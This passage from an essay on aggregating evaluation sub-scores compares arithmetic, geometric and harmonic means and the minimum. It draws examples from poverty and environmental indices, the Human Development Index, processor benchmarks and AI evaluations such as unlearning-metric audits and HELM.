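Checks can be combined case by case only if they apply to the same cases, and often they don't. The unlearning audit tests faithfulness and stability on different sets of models, so no item goes through all three checks. Poverty researchers have the same difficulty, because Alkire and Foster's method generally needs one survey that covers every indicator for each household. *Multidimensional poverty analysis*, a World Bank blog post on the dispute, lists the ability to use the best available data for each dimension as an advantage of Ravallion's dashboard. An AI developer who tests coding on one benchmark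 and medical knowledge on another likewise has no overlap to report.

When the checks cover the same cases, Ravallion's position allows a reply to Alkire and Foster. He asks for several credible indices, and a joint pass rate needs no weights, so an evaluator could add it to the profile as another entry. The World Bank's post goes further and calls the choice between a single index and a dashboard a false dichotomy, because the most interesting question is how the dimensions interrelate. *Measuring Multidimensional Poverty* follows this approach with ten indicators for 101 developing countries. It starts with a dashboard and then describes which deprivations people experience together.

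Reporting every combination of passes and failures becomes impractical as the number of checks grows. Two checks divide the cases into four groups (passed both, only A, only B, or neither), which fit in a small table or Venn diagram, but ten checks create 1,024 possible groups. An evaluator could instead report the share of cases that fail no checks, one check, and two or more, along with any pair of failures that is especially dangerous together. For a medical chatbot, that might be answers that are both wrong and highly confident.

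Burnell and colleagues propose a more general solution, releasing the result for every test case. Anyone could then calculate the joint pass rate, use a different aggregation rule or look for unexpected patterns. They describe an AI system for breast cancer screening that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed some cancers that all six had found. This pattern suggests that the system and the radiologists would do better together, but it can't be seen in the overall scores. However, few researchers release such data. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.

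They also want researchers to publish information about each test case, which can conflict with keeping a benchmark useful. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark creators to hold some questions back, because models may train on anything public. A compromise is to publish a grid of passes and failures without the questions. Readers could still calculate the overlap, but they couldn't see what the failed questions had in common.

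## Can one check make up for another, and do the scales permit it?

Readers who have the result of every test case can combine the checks however they like, but not every combination makes sense. A combination should let a good result on one check make up for a bad one only if that suits the purpose of the score, and its arithmetic must suit the way the checks were measured. Both requirements are easy to overlook because a formula returns a number even when they aren't met.

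Compensation is easiest to defend when the things being measured can substitute for one another. Phosphorus and nitrogen both cause eutrophication, the excess of nutrients that makes algae overrun lakes and rivers. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, takes a kiloton of phosphorus to have ten times the effect of a kiloton of nitrogen. Cutting nitrogen by ten kilotons then offsets an extra kiloton of phosphorus, and a sum with weights of 10 and 1 measures the combined effect. Sulphur dioxide causes acid rain instead, and chemistry provides no such exchange rate between it and phosphorus, so weights for those two would have to come from people's judgment of how much acid rain they would accept for cleaner lakes.

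Some AI evaluations resemble the case of phosphorus and nitrogen. If 70% of a company's customers ask its chatbot about billing and 30% about delivery, then 0.7 times the billing accuracy plus 0.3 times the delivery accuracy is the share of customers who get a correct answer. Better answers about billing can make up for worse ones about delivery, at least if the company cares only about that share. The unlearning audit's criteria are closer to what Gilda and Gilda call serial, because stability is of little use in a metric that can't detect whether a model contains the knowledge being tested.

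Refusing all compensation also has a drawback. Welsch describes an extreme position, "ultra-strong sustainability", under which a country must preserve every asset, down to individual species and minerals. This position needs no index, because any loss counts as failure, but it would also forbid using up any oil or ore.

### Which rules survive a change of units

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. If a judge rates answers as poor, fair or good, the labels 1, 2 and 3 carry the same information as 1, 2 and 10. An *interval* scale also has meaningful differences, but its zero is arbitrary, so ratios depend on the unit. For example, 20 °C is twice 10 °C in number, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. A *ratio* scale has a natural zero, so ratios are meaningful too. Twenty kilograms is twice ten kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

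In *Meaningful environmental indices* (2004), Ebert and Welsch asked which aggregation rules give the same ranking after any permissible change of units. Welsch uses pollution figures from the Netherlands as an example. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. Phosphorus can also be expressed as the amount of nitrogen with the same effect, which multiplies its figures by ten.

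| Rule | Unit for nutrients | 1980 | 1985 | Pollution has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | phosphorus | 258 | 255 | fallen |
| Arithmetic mean | nitrogen | 1,635 | 1,650 | risen |
| Geometric mean | phosphorus | 253.5 | 249.0 | fallen |
| Geometric mean | nitrogen | 801.6 | 787.4 | fallen |

Multiplying one variable by ten gives it ten times the influence on a sum. If two years are compared using a geometric mean of two variables, the same change multiplies both years' results by √10, so their order stays the same.

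The general results depend on what can change independently:

| What the checks have in common | Rules whose rankings survive |
|---|---|
| Nothing: each has its own arbitrary zero and its own unit | none that combines the checks; at best, one check decides alone |
| The unit, but each has its own arbitrary zero | weighted arithmetic mean |
| A natural zero for each, but separate units | weighted geometric mean |
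| A natural zero for each and a shared unit | any power mean, including the minimum |

These results assume that the total changes smoothly and never falls when a sub-score improves. The first row applies to some water-quality indices, which combine temperature with the amounts of various pollutants. Welsch concludes that no rule can combine these without making the ranking depend on the choice of units.

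AI sub-scores have the same problem even though they all run from 0 to 1, because someone had to choose what counts as 0. In the unlearning audit, for example, an auditor could reasonably rescale faithfulness so that guessing gets 0 instead of 0.5 and perfect ordering still gets 1. Exact Memorization's faithfulness then falls from 0.817 to 0.634, and Paraphrased Probability's from 0.707 to 0.414. Before the rescaling, Paraphrased Probability led by 0.820 to 0.802 on a plain average of the three sub-scores. Afterwards, with no new measurements, Exact Memorization leads by 0.741 to 0.722. It also leads by 0.687 to 0.562 on the nested harmonic mean, where the two metrics had tied.

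The ranking by arithmetic mean would have stayed the same if the auditor had only moved the zero. But the rescaling also stretches the upper half of the faithfulness scale to twice its length, which doubles the weight of each difference in faithfulness. Normalising by the range or spread of the data also alters the weights, and they can shift again when new observations arrive. Welsch notes that fixed reference values prevent these later shifts, though choosing them is somewhat arbitrary too.

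Ordinal ratings support even less arithmetic. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of three ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for each steered answer, which treats a 2 as exactly twice as good as a 1. Suppose one method gets three 2s on half of its answers and scores 0 on the rest, for an average of 1.0. Another always gets one 2 and two 1s, for an average of 1.2. If the top rating were labelled 3 instead of 2, the averages would be 1.5 and 1.29, so the first method would rank higher even though the judge's opinion of every answer was the same.

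The minimum can work with ordinal ratings if each label means the same thing on every check. Cochrane's tool for medical trials sets the overall risk of bias at least as high as the risk in the worst domain. This requires "high risk" to be comparable across domains, but it doesn't require measuring how much worse "high risk" is than "some concerns".

Evaluators could also ignore the sizes of the differences and compare candidates in pairs, as Munda and Nardo suggest for weights that express importance. The trouble is that the results can go round in a circle. Welsch gives an example with three pollutants in three years:

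| Year | Pollutant 1 | Pollutant 2 | Pollutant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Two of the three pollutants rise from year 1 to year 2, and two rise from year 2 to year 3, so pollution seems to get worse both times. Yet two of the three are lower in year 3 than in year 1.

If no rule suits the scales, Welsch suggests computing many indices, with different normalisations and formulas, and reporting how many show an improvement. A researcher could compare two AI systems the same way. If one system does better on nearly every reasonable index, the scale problem matters little for that comparison.

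### Pass rates and error rates

Even a check with a natural zero may have more than one. The same results can be scored as a pass rate, which is zero when a system fails every case, or as an error rate, which is zero when it passes every case. Suppose system A has pass rates of 0.98 and 0.80 on two checks, and system B has pass rates of 0.90 and 0.87. Their error rates are then 0.02 and 0.20 for A, and 0.10 and 0.13 for B.

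| Rule | Pass rates: A | Pass rates: B | Error rates: A | Error rates: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | **0.890** | 0.885 | **0.110** | 0.115 |
| Geometric mean | **0.8854** | 0.8849 | **0.063** | 0.114 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.881 | **0.885** | **0.036** | 0.113 |

Bold marks the better figure in each pair, which is the higher one for pass rates and the lower one for error rates. The harmonic mean favours B when computed from pass rates and A when computed from error rates. The arithmetic mean favours A both ways, and its two rankings always agree because the average error rate is 1 minus the average pass rate. The geometric mean is also consistent for these figures, but it would not be if A's second pass rate were 0.795. It would then favour B on pass rates (0.885 to 0.883) and still favour A on error rates.

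The reversal happens because small numbers dominate a harmonic mean. The harmonic mean of A's pass rates is pulled towards its weaker result, 0.80, while the harmonic mean of its error rates is pulled towards its better result, 0.02, and largely unaffected by the 0.20. An evaluator who works with error rates and wants to penalise weakness needs an exponent above 1. The quadratic mean (*p* = 2) gives 0.142 for A and 0.116 for B, so B ranks higher.

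Dorna and colleagues' forgetting score combines four metrics on which a high value means that the model still remembers. They correctly subtract each value from 1 before taking the harmonic mean, so the metric showing the most remaining knowledge has the most influence on the score. Without the subtraction, the metric showing the least would have dominated.

Neither zero is correct for every purpose. Raising a pass rate from 0.98 to 0.99 increases it by about 1% but halves the number of errors. Someone who has to deal with each error will care about the halving. But that person probably shouldn't use any harmonic mean, because the effects of separate errors add up.

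### Averages that stand for a real quantity

In the 1980s, computer engineers had a similar dispute over how to summarise a computer's speed on several programs in one number. They often divided each program's running time by its time on a reference machine. Philip Fleming and John Wallace, in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), showed that ranking computers by the arithmetic mean of these ratios can give different results depending on the reference machine. They recommended the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking whichever reference machine is used. James Smith replied in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988) that a consistent number can still be the wrong one. He thought a summary should follow total running time because users wait for their work to finish, and the geometric mean doesn't follow it.

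An invented example illustrates both sides' arguments. Computer X runs two programs in 10 and 80 seconds, and computer Y runs them in 20 and 40 seconds. With X as the reference, Y's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. With Y as the reference, X's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 either way, so the computers come out equal. But someone who runs each program once waits 90 seconds with X and 60 with Y, while someone who runs the first program ten times for each run of the second waits 180 seconds with X and 240 with Y. The total times are equal only for someone who runs the first program four times as often as the second.

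Smith's approach also settles which mean to use for speeds. Suppose a machine processes one batch of 40 tasks at 10 tasks an hour and another batch of 40 at 40 tasks an hour. The batches take four hours and one hour, so the machine completes 80 tasks in five hours, or 16 an hour. That is the harmonic mean:

2 / (1/10 + 1/40) = 16.

The arithmetic mean, 25, would be right if the machine had spent equal time at each speed instead of completing equal batches. The geometric mean, 20, is wrong in both cases. Total time determines the correct average, so we don't have to decide whether speeds should compensate for each other.

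The industry mostly sided with Fleming and Wallace. The widely used SPEC benchmarks for processors summarise their results with a geometric mean. This makes some sense for a published score, because its readers run very different programs and there is no total time that they all share.

For validity checks, the corresponding question is what real-world quantity the composite score is supposed to equal. The chatbot's weighted accuracy is a share of customers, the F-measure is a ratio of counts, and a product of pass rates is the share of cases that pass several independent stages. But the audit of unlearning metrics takes the harmonic mean of a probability and two measures of relative difference, and the result doesn't equal any real-world quantity.

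An auditor could design the checks so that there is an answer. Suppose that 60% of unlearned models will stay as they are, users will compress 30%, and attackers will retrain 10%. If a metric wrongly reports that the knowledge is gone in 5%, 8% and 40% of these cases, the overall error rate is

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.094.

This is an arithmetic mean whose weights come from forecasts of use. Retraining is the rarest case but contributes the most to the total. The forecasts may be poor, and an auditor may consider some errors worse than others, but people can at least argue about both. The stability scores in the existing audits aren't error rates, so they can't directly replace the numbers in this formula.

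### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ran into both questions when it changed the formula of its Human Development Index (HDI) in 2010. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person, each rescaled to a range from 0 to 1. Income enters as a logarithm, so an extra dollar counts for less in a richer country. For 20 years the HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three components. The 2010 report replaced it with the geometric mean:

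HDI = (*I*<sub>life</sub> × *I*<sub>schooling</sub> × *I*<sub>income</sub>)<sup>1/3</sup>.

The UNDP wanted to stop treating the components as perfect substitutes, which meant that a gain in income could always offset a loss in health at a constant rate. The geometric mean also has the advantage that Ebert and Welsch identified. According to the United Nations technical note, the maximum value chosen for a component no longer affects percentage comparisons between countries, because it divides every country's result by the same factor. The minimum still matters because it sets the zero.

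Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would keep a country's HDI the same if its people lived one year less. With life expectancy *L*, income per person *Y* and the minimums of 20 years and $163 used in 2010, the value of a year works out at

*Y* × ln(*Y*/163) / (*L* − 20).

One more dollar raises the income component by a fraction 1/(*Y* ln(*Y*/163)), which is large when income is just above the minimum. One more year of life raises the life component by a fraction 1/(*L* − 20). Dividing the second fraction by the first gives the formula, with the income term in the numerator.

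| | Zimbabwe | Qatar |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $176 | $79,426 |
| Life expectancy | 47 years | 76 years |
| Value of a year, geometric mean | $0.51 | $8,800 |
| Value of a year, arithmetic mean with the same bounds | about $18 | about $8,200 |
| Value of a year, geometric mean with a minimum income of $100 | about $3.70 | about $9,500 |

Under the new formula, a geometric mean, Zimbabwe could raise its HDI with a policy that added 52 cents to average income and cut life expectancy by a year. Ravallion found that the formula's implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times higher. With an arithmetic mean and the 2010 bounds, a year is worth about 10% of income in every country, so its money value is still higher in richer countries. In Zimbabwe, the geometric mean lowers this share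 to less than 0.3%.

Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). Rodríguez replied that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and that nobody should read the trade-offs as the value of a life. On this view, the large figures for rich countries show only that more income adds little to people's capabilities there. Rodríguez also answered the complaint that the new formula made Africa look worse. Africa's average HDI was 0.389, or 62.3% of the world figure, compared with 64.1% under the old formula.

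Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this inconsistent. The UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs, so it couldn't also claim that trade-offs were irrelevant. Ravallion agreed that perfect substitution had been a flaw but preferred to fix it with an index devised by Satya Chakravarty.

Ravallion's argument is the stronger one. Any formula that combines life expectancy and income implies how much of one makes up for a loss of the other, whatever the result is called. The 1.8 percentage points don't weaken this objection, because a formula can change a continent's average very little and still imply a strange trade-off in its poorest countries.

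*On Human Development Indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2018) later offered a stronger defence, in response to the economist Sudhir Anand, who had argued that an extra year of life should count equally everywhere. Fleurbaey answers that most people would rather live an extra year in good conditions than in poverty, so the year adds more to a country's HDI when income and schooling are higher. This doesn't mean that saving lives in Italy should take priority over saving lives in Zimbabwe, because a judgement about the whole world can give extra weight to improvements in the worst-off countries. That weighting belongs in a second step, which the UNDP's list of national scores leaves out.

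This reasonably explains why a year could count for less in Zimbabwe's score, but not why the figure is as low as 51 cents. Much of the reason is the income chosen as the scale's zero. That minimum, $163, was the lowest national income on record, Zimbabwe's own in 2008, so the country's income component was only about 0.01. With a minimum of $100, a year in Zimbabwe would be worth about seven times as much, while the figure for Qatar would rise by only 8%.

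Fleurbaey accepts that geometric means are sensitive to where the zero is set but thinks people shouldn't exaggerate the problem. If two components are at 0.5, a small change in the third has only a moderate effect unless the third is below about 0.02, as Zimbabwe's was. Fleurbaey would either set each zero at a level so catastrophic that the other components stop mattering, or test whether the conclusions hold with other zeros. For schooling, the zero might even belong below no years of school, because people who never attended school still learn a great deal from their families.

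Chance-level faithfulness comes close to that kind of zero, since stability adds nothing to a metric that does no better than guessing. The $163 income was only the lowest value in the data, so it isn't a zero of that kind.

Replacing the formula may not solve every problem, either. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings of countries. It proposes an index without the assumptions responsible for either problem. An evaluator who looks only at the trade-offs, or only at the ranking, could easily miss one of these problems.

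### Redefining a sub-score

The UNDP's choice of a minimum income helped define a sub-score, and it mattered a great deal before anyone took a mean. In another example, the two audits of unlearning metrics combine the sub-scores with the same nested harmonic mean, but Truth Ratio tied for third among 12 metrics in 2025 and came ninth among the same 12 in 2026.

| Truth Ratio | 2025 audit | 2026 audit |
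|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.95 | 0.947 |
| Stability under quantization | 0.92 | 0.996 |
| Stability under relearning | 0.43 | 0.234 |
| Overall | 0.73 | 0.542 |
| Rank among the same 12 metrics | joint third | ninth |

Between the audits, Lee and colleagues redefined stability to penalise changes in both directions. For relearning, Dorna and colleagues had divided the retain model's change by the unlearned model's change and capped the result at 1. If the retain model's reading rises by 0.10, the two definitions give:

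| Rise in the unlearned model's reading | 2025 definition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

A metric that barely changes when a model relearns the facts gets the maximum score under the first definition and a score near zero under the second. Choosing between an arithmetic and a harmonic mean could not offset a difference that large. The new definition is more lenient in one respect, because it gives a higher score when the unlearned model recovers faster than the retain model learns.

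But the new definition can't be blamed for all of Truth Ratio's fall, because the audits differ in other ways. Dorna and colleagues used roughly 400 unlearned models, while Lee and colleagues used 150. The 2025 quantization test covered only models unlearned with a low learning rate, because quantization is most likely to bring knowledge back in those. Faithfulness also changed for several metrics although its formula stayed the same. For example, Exact Memorization's faithfulness fell from 0.90 to 0.817.

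The published figures suggest that the choice of models mattered a lot. The score of ROUGE, a metric that counts overlapping words, fell from 0.48 to 0.203. Lee and colleagues attribute its poor relearning results to rapid recovery. But the new definition penalizes rapid recovery less than the old one did, so if they are right, the fall must come mainly from the models.

The quantization results support the same conclusion. MIA-LOSS is a membership inference test that uses a model's prediction errors, and its stability under quantization rose from 0.48 to 0.935. A model that scored *x* under the old definition scores at most 2*x*/(1 + *x*) under the new one. If the 2025 figure of 0.48 is an average over models, changing the definition on the same models could have raised it to at most 0.65.

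These increases also account for most of Truth Ratio's drop in rank. If it had kept its 2025 score of 0.73, it would still have dropped to eighth in 2026, because three of the four membership inference metrics had overtaken it. Its lower score moved it down one more place.

The aggregation rule affected Truth Ratio's rank less than the change of audit did. An arithmetic mean with the same weights would have put Truth Ratio third in 2025 and eighth in 2026, close to its harmonic-mean rank in both years. To find out how much of the change in rank between the two years comes from the definition of stability, researchers would have to apply both definitions to the same set of models.

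## How much does a single score leave out?

The choice of mean hardly affected Truth Ratio's rank among the unlearning metrics. But someone who sees only its total of 0.542 can't tell that one of its three sub-scores is 0.234, because three mediocre sub-scores could give the same total.

### What a total implies about the worst check

Suppose a reader knows the composite score C and the number of checks *n*, but none of the sub-scores. The worst check is as low as it can be when all the others are perfect, because any other fault would account for part of the shortfall. Setting the other *n* − 1 sub-scores to 1 and solving for the remaining one, *s*, gives

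- arithmetic mean: *s* = *n*C − (*n* − 1), or 0 if this is negative
- geometric mean: *s* = C<sup>n</sup>
- harmonic mean: *s* = C / (C + *n*(1 − C)).

For a composite score of 0.9, the worst check can be as low as this:

| Number of checks | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
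| 20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.90 |

With three checks, a harmonic mean of 0.9 guarantees a lowest score only 0.05 higher than an arithmetic mean of 0.9 does. With ten, an arithmetic mean of 0.9 is compatible with total failure on one check. A harmonic mean of 0.9 always rules that out, but the lowest score it guarantees approaches zero as evaluators add checks. To be sure that none of ten checks is below 0.70, a reader would need a harmonic mean of at least 0.959 or an arithmetic mean of at least 0.970.

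A high combined score limits how many checks can be weak. If the arithmetic mean is 0.9, at most a fifth of the checks can score 0.5 or less, and if the harmonic mean is 0.9, at most a ninth can, however many checks there are. With 20 checks, that allows four weak ones under the arithmetic mean and two under the harmonic mean. This may be enough if the checks are interchangeable topics in a school subject, but it gives little reassurance if one of the 20 is whether a medical chatbot gets drug doses right.

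When the weights are unequal and the harmonic mean is C, a check with weight *w* can score as low as 1/(1 + (1/C − 1)/*w*). In the audit, stability under relearning has a weight of a quarter, so Truth Ratio's total implies a relearning result of at least 0.228. The actual result is barely above that because the other two results are nearly perfect.

### The 20 unlearning metrics under three rules

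A single score can lose this much detail and still rank systems sensibly. Lee and colleagues audited 20 metrics, and the table ranks some of them by an equal-weight arithmetic mean, by the published nested harmonic mean, and by the minimum.

| Metric | Arithmetic mean | Published score | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit Lens | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Extraction Strength | 3 | 3 | 3 |
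| Paraphrased Probability | 4 | joint 7 | 4 |
| Exact Memorization | 5 | joint 7 | 9 |
| MIA-Min-K | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| MIA-Min-K, scaled | 10 | joint 5 | 6 |
| Fisher | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Truth Ratio | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| CKA | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The top three are the same under every rule, and so are the bottom two. The order changes in the middle, where the published totals are close together, from 0.790 in fourth place to 0.716 in thirteenth.

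MIA-Min-K is a membership inference test based on the words to which a model assigns the lowest probability. It scores 0.907 for faithfulness and 0.923 for stability under quantization, but only 0.532 for stability under relearning. It therefore drops from seventh to tenth to twelfth as the rule gets stricter. A harmonic mean with equal weights would also put it tenth, so the audit's unequal weights don't explain the drop. An arithmetic mean with the audit's weights would put it fourth, compared with twelfth under the minimum.

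The scaled version of the same test compares each reading with one from a model that never saw the data. Its sub-scores are 0.891, 0.710 and 0.697. The original version has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.787 to 0.766, but the scaled version scores higher under the other two rules. As with Exact Memorization and Paraphrased Probability, one metric is more robust to compression and the other to retraining.

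Across all 20 metrics, the published score has a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.92 with the arithmetic mean and 0.96 with the minimum. The correlation between the arithmetic mean and the minimum is 0.87.

### Conflicting evidence from other evaluations

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *ATLAS* and reached a different conclusion. They tested 26 language models on long texts and combined three category scores with a harmonic mean. For texts of up to 128,000 tokens, switching to an arithmetic mean produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.995 with the original and moved no model by more than three places. The geometric mean agreed even more closely. The minimum had a correlation of 0.945 and moved one model by seven places. For texts of up to a million tokens, all the correlations were at least 0.988. They conclude that the harmonic mean is a conservative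 default rather than a critical assumption.

That is a fair conclusion about their leaderboard, but they compared the rules only at the last step. Each category score is an arithmetic mean of several tests, so much of the compensation between high and low scores had already happened. On the longest texts, GPT-5.2 scored 98 out of 100 for learning from examples and 31 for answering questions. Both results go into the same category average, so even the minimum of the three categories doesn't show the 31.

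Park and Kim (2026), in *PRISM-VLM*, used the harmonic mean of seven sub-scores, including accuracy, counting and resistance to false premises, to score 42 small models that handle both images and text. Some models moved by up to ten places under an arithmetic mean, but the rank correlation never fell below 0.94 with an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean or the minimum.

These two findings are compatible. If two rankings of *n* systems have a rank correlation of *r*, the typical shift (the root mean square) is

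√((1 − *r*)(*n*² − 1) / 6).

When two rankings of 42 models have a correlation of 0.94, a model's place typically differs by about four between them, so a shift of ten is unsurprising. Although the correlation sounds like near-perfect agreement, these differences can matter a great deal to someone choosing between the models in third and seventh place.

The largest reversal in rank comes from face de-identification, which alters images so that recognition software can't identify the person but keeps information such as age, expression and gaze. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 12 methods one sub-score for privacy, one for image quality and three for different kinds of facial information. Adv-Makeup, which alters the area around the eyes, preserves nearly all of the information but scores 0.012 for privacy. It ranks first on the arithmetic mean (0.673)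 and last on the harmonic mean (0.056). CIAGAN, which replaces the whole face, ranks last on the arithmetic mean and sixth on the harmonic mean.

Across the 12 methods, the rank correlation between the arithmetic and harmonic means is only 0.03, and between the arithmetic mean and the minimum it is −0.20. The stricter rules, the harmonic mean and the minimum, are better supported here. Wei and colleagues ran the altered images through face recognition software set to mistake two different people for the same person once in a thousand comparisons. Adv-Makeup never fooled it, while CIAGAN fooled it 96% of the time. Returning every image unchanged would score 0 for privacy, at least 0.5 for quality and 1 for each kind of information, so its arithmetic mean would be at least 0.70, higher than that of any of the 12 methods.

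### The translation scores in HELM Lite

Gilda and Gilda ranked models by mean score and by minimum score, using results from HELM Lite, a public leaderboard run by Stanford researchers. It covers 54 models on ten tests, including mathematics, law, medicine and translation. No model is in the top five of both rankings, and one model moves by 21 places between them.

Gilda and Gilda see this as evidence that models can get a high mean by doing well on easy tests, but must avoid collapsing on the hardest ones to get a high minimum. But one of the ten tests grades translations on an unusual scale, BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a reference translation. A good translator often chooses different words from the reference, so even an excellent translation can score far below 1. Gilda and Gilda report a translation result of 0.26, while the top models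 score 0.96 on school mathematics and 0.86 on medical questions.

If translation is the lowest sub-score for nearly every model, the minimum mostly ranks the models by BLEU and leaves out the other nine tests. Suppose one model scores 0.90 on each of those nine tests and 0.24 on BLEU, and another scores 0.60 and 0.25. The second model has the higher minimum. If a BLEU of 0.26 counted as full marks, the two BLEU scores would become 0.92 and 0.96. The minimums would be 0.90 and 0.60, so the first model would rank higher.

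Gilda and Gilda also analysed HELM Capabilities, which has 22 models and five tests, none of them translation. Four of the top five models by mean are also in the top five by minimum. This suggests that BLEU explains much of the complete turnover in HELM Lite, although the two leaderboards differ in other ways too. BLEU doesn't explain all the disagreement between the rules, since their rank correlation is about the same on both leaderboards (0.87 for HELM Capabilities and 0.89 for HELM Lite). In HELM Capabilities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fifth to twelfth because it scored 0.28 on a set of hard mathematics problems, which looks like a real weakness. Ranking HELM Lite with the translation test removed or rescaled would show more directly how much BLEU matters, but Gilda and Gilda don't report such a ranking.

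The table puts the comparisons side by side.

| Evaluation | Systems | Rules compared | Rank correlation | Typical shift | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, up to 128,000 tokens | 26 | harmonic, arithmetic | 0.995 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Huang and colleagues, up to 128,000 tokens | 26 | harmonic, minimum | 0.945 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Park and Kim | 42 | harmonic, arithmetic | at least 0.94 | at most 4.2 | 10 |
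| Lee and colleagues | 20 | arithmetic, minimum | 0.87 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Gilda and Gilda, HELM Capabilities | 22 | arithmetic, minimum | 0.87 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Gilda and Gilda, HELM Lite | 54 | arithmetic, minimum | 0.89 | 7.3 | 21 |
| Wei and colleagues | 12 | harmonic, arithmetic | 0.03 | 4.8 | 11 |

### Why the rules agree in some evaluations and not in others

An approximation helps to explain these differences. If a system's sub-scores have an arithmetic mean of A and a variance of V, and none of them is close to zero, the power mean with exponent *p* is roughly

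A − (1 − *p*)V / (2A).

For the harmonic mean, the penalty for imbalance is therefore about V/A. Switching from the average to the harmonic mean reverses the ranking of two systems only if their penalties differ by more than their averages do.

When the same checks are hard for every system, the profiles have similar shapes and the systems receive similar penalties, so their order stays much the same. This tends to happen when sub-scores rise and fall together. The order also tends to hold when the systems differ greatly in overall strength, because a modest difference in penalties can't close a large gap.

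The results from Huang and colleagues fit this account. Two of their three categories are basic operations, such as finding a passage, and applications, such as understanding code. The rank correlation between these two categories was 0.74 on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and 0.88 on texts of up to a million tokens. The minimum also agreed better with the harmonic mean on the longer texts (0.988, compared with 0.945). However, the gap between the best and worst models also grew, from 44 to 55 points, so we can't separate the two explanations from these results.

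Face de-identification is the opposite case. The less a method changes a face, the more information survives and the easier the person is to recognise. Among the 12 methods, the rank correlation between privacy and the preservation of visible traits such as age is −0.87. Methods that do well on one therefore tend to do poorly on the other, and the penalties differ greatly.

A test's scale affects which differences enter the variance. A test on which every model scores about 0.25 increases the variance for all of them, but most for models that are excellent at everything else. A strong model in HELM Lite can therefore fall relative to its rivals under a stricter rule, even if it is no worse than they are at translation.

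Agreement between rules doesn't show that a total leaves little out, because every rule may lose the same information. Three of the models tested by Park and Kim have almost identical totals:

| | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.576 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.627 | 0.635 | 0.624 |
| Minimum | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.357 |
| Accuracy | 0.611 | 0.686 | 0.697 |
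| Resistance to false premises | 0.556 | 0.716 | 0.517 |
| Resistance to pressure | 0.890 | 0.314 | 0.357 |

The last row is the share of correct answers that a model keeps when a user challenges them up to three times. Qwen3-VL-2B keeps 89% of its correct answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash keeps 31%. That difference would matter to a company building a chatbot for customers who often dispute answers, but none of the three totals reflects it.

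In the same study, the definition of this check affected the ranking more than the choice of aggregation rule did. The user only expresses doubt in the first two challenges and suggests a specific wrong answer in the third, so Park and Kim tried a version that penalises a model only for adopting the wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on the check rose from 0.08 to 0.78, which would raise its total from 0.31 to 0.61. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the old one, lower than after any change of aggregation rule.

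### When a sub-score adds information

Even when a total misses this much, publishing the sub-scores may not help, because a sub-score from a handful of questions can be mostly noise. The total may then be a better estimate of the ability that the sub-score is supposed to measure than the sub-score itself. Educational testers often face this problem when parents or teachers ask for separate marks on each part of an exam.

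Shelby Haberman, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, proposed a criterion in 2008. A sub-score adds value if it predicts the test-taker's true level on that part of the test better than the total does. The true level is the average that the person would get over endless repetitions of the test. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers. If the sub-score has a reliability of *r*<sub>s</sub>, the total has a reliability of *r*<sub>x</sub>, and their true levels have a correlation of ρ, the condition is

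*r*<sub>s</sub> > ρ² *r*<sub>x</sub>.

A sub-score passes if it is precise, or if it measures something that the total doesn't. Suppose the true pass rates of a group of AI models are around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.09, similar to the spread of the coding scores in ATLAS. With 100 questions, each measured pass rate has a standard error of 0.05, so its reliability is

0.09² / (0.09² + 0.05²) = 0.76.

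If the total has a reliability of 0.98, the sub-score adds value only if ρ is below 0.88. With 1,000 questions, the sub-score's reliability rises to 0.97, and it adds value as long as ρ is below 0.995. People evaluating an AI model can often ask it thousands of questions, which is impractical with schoolchildren, so more sub-scores should add value in AI evaluations.

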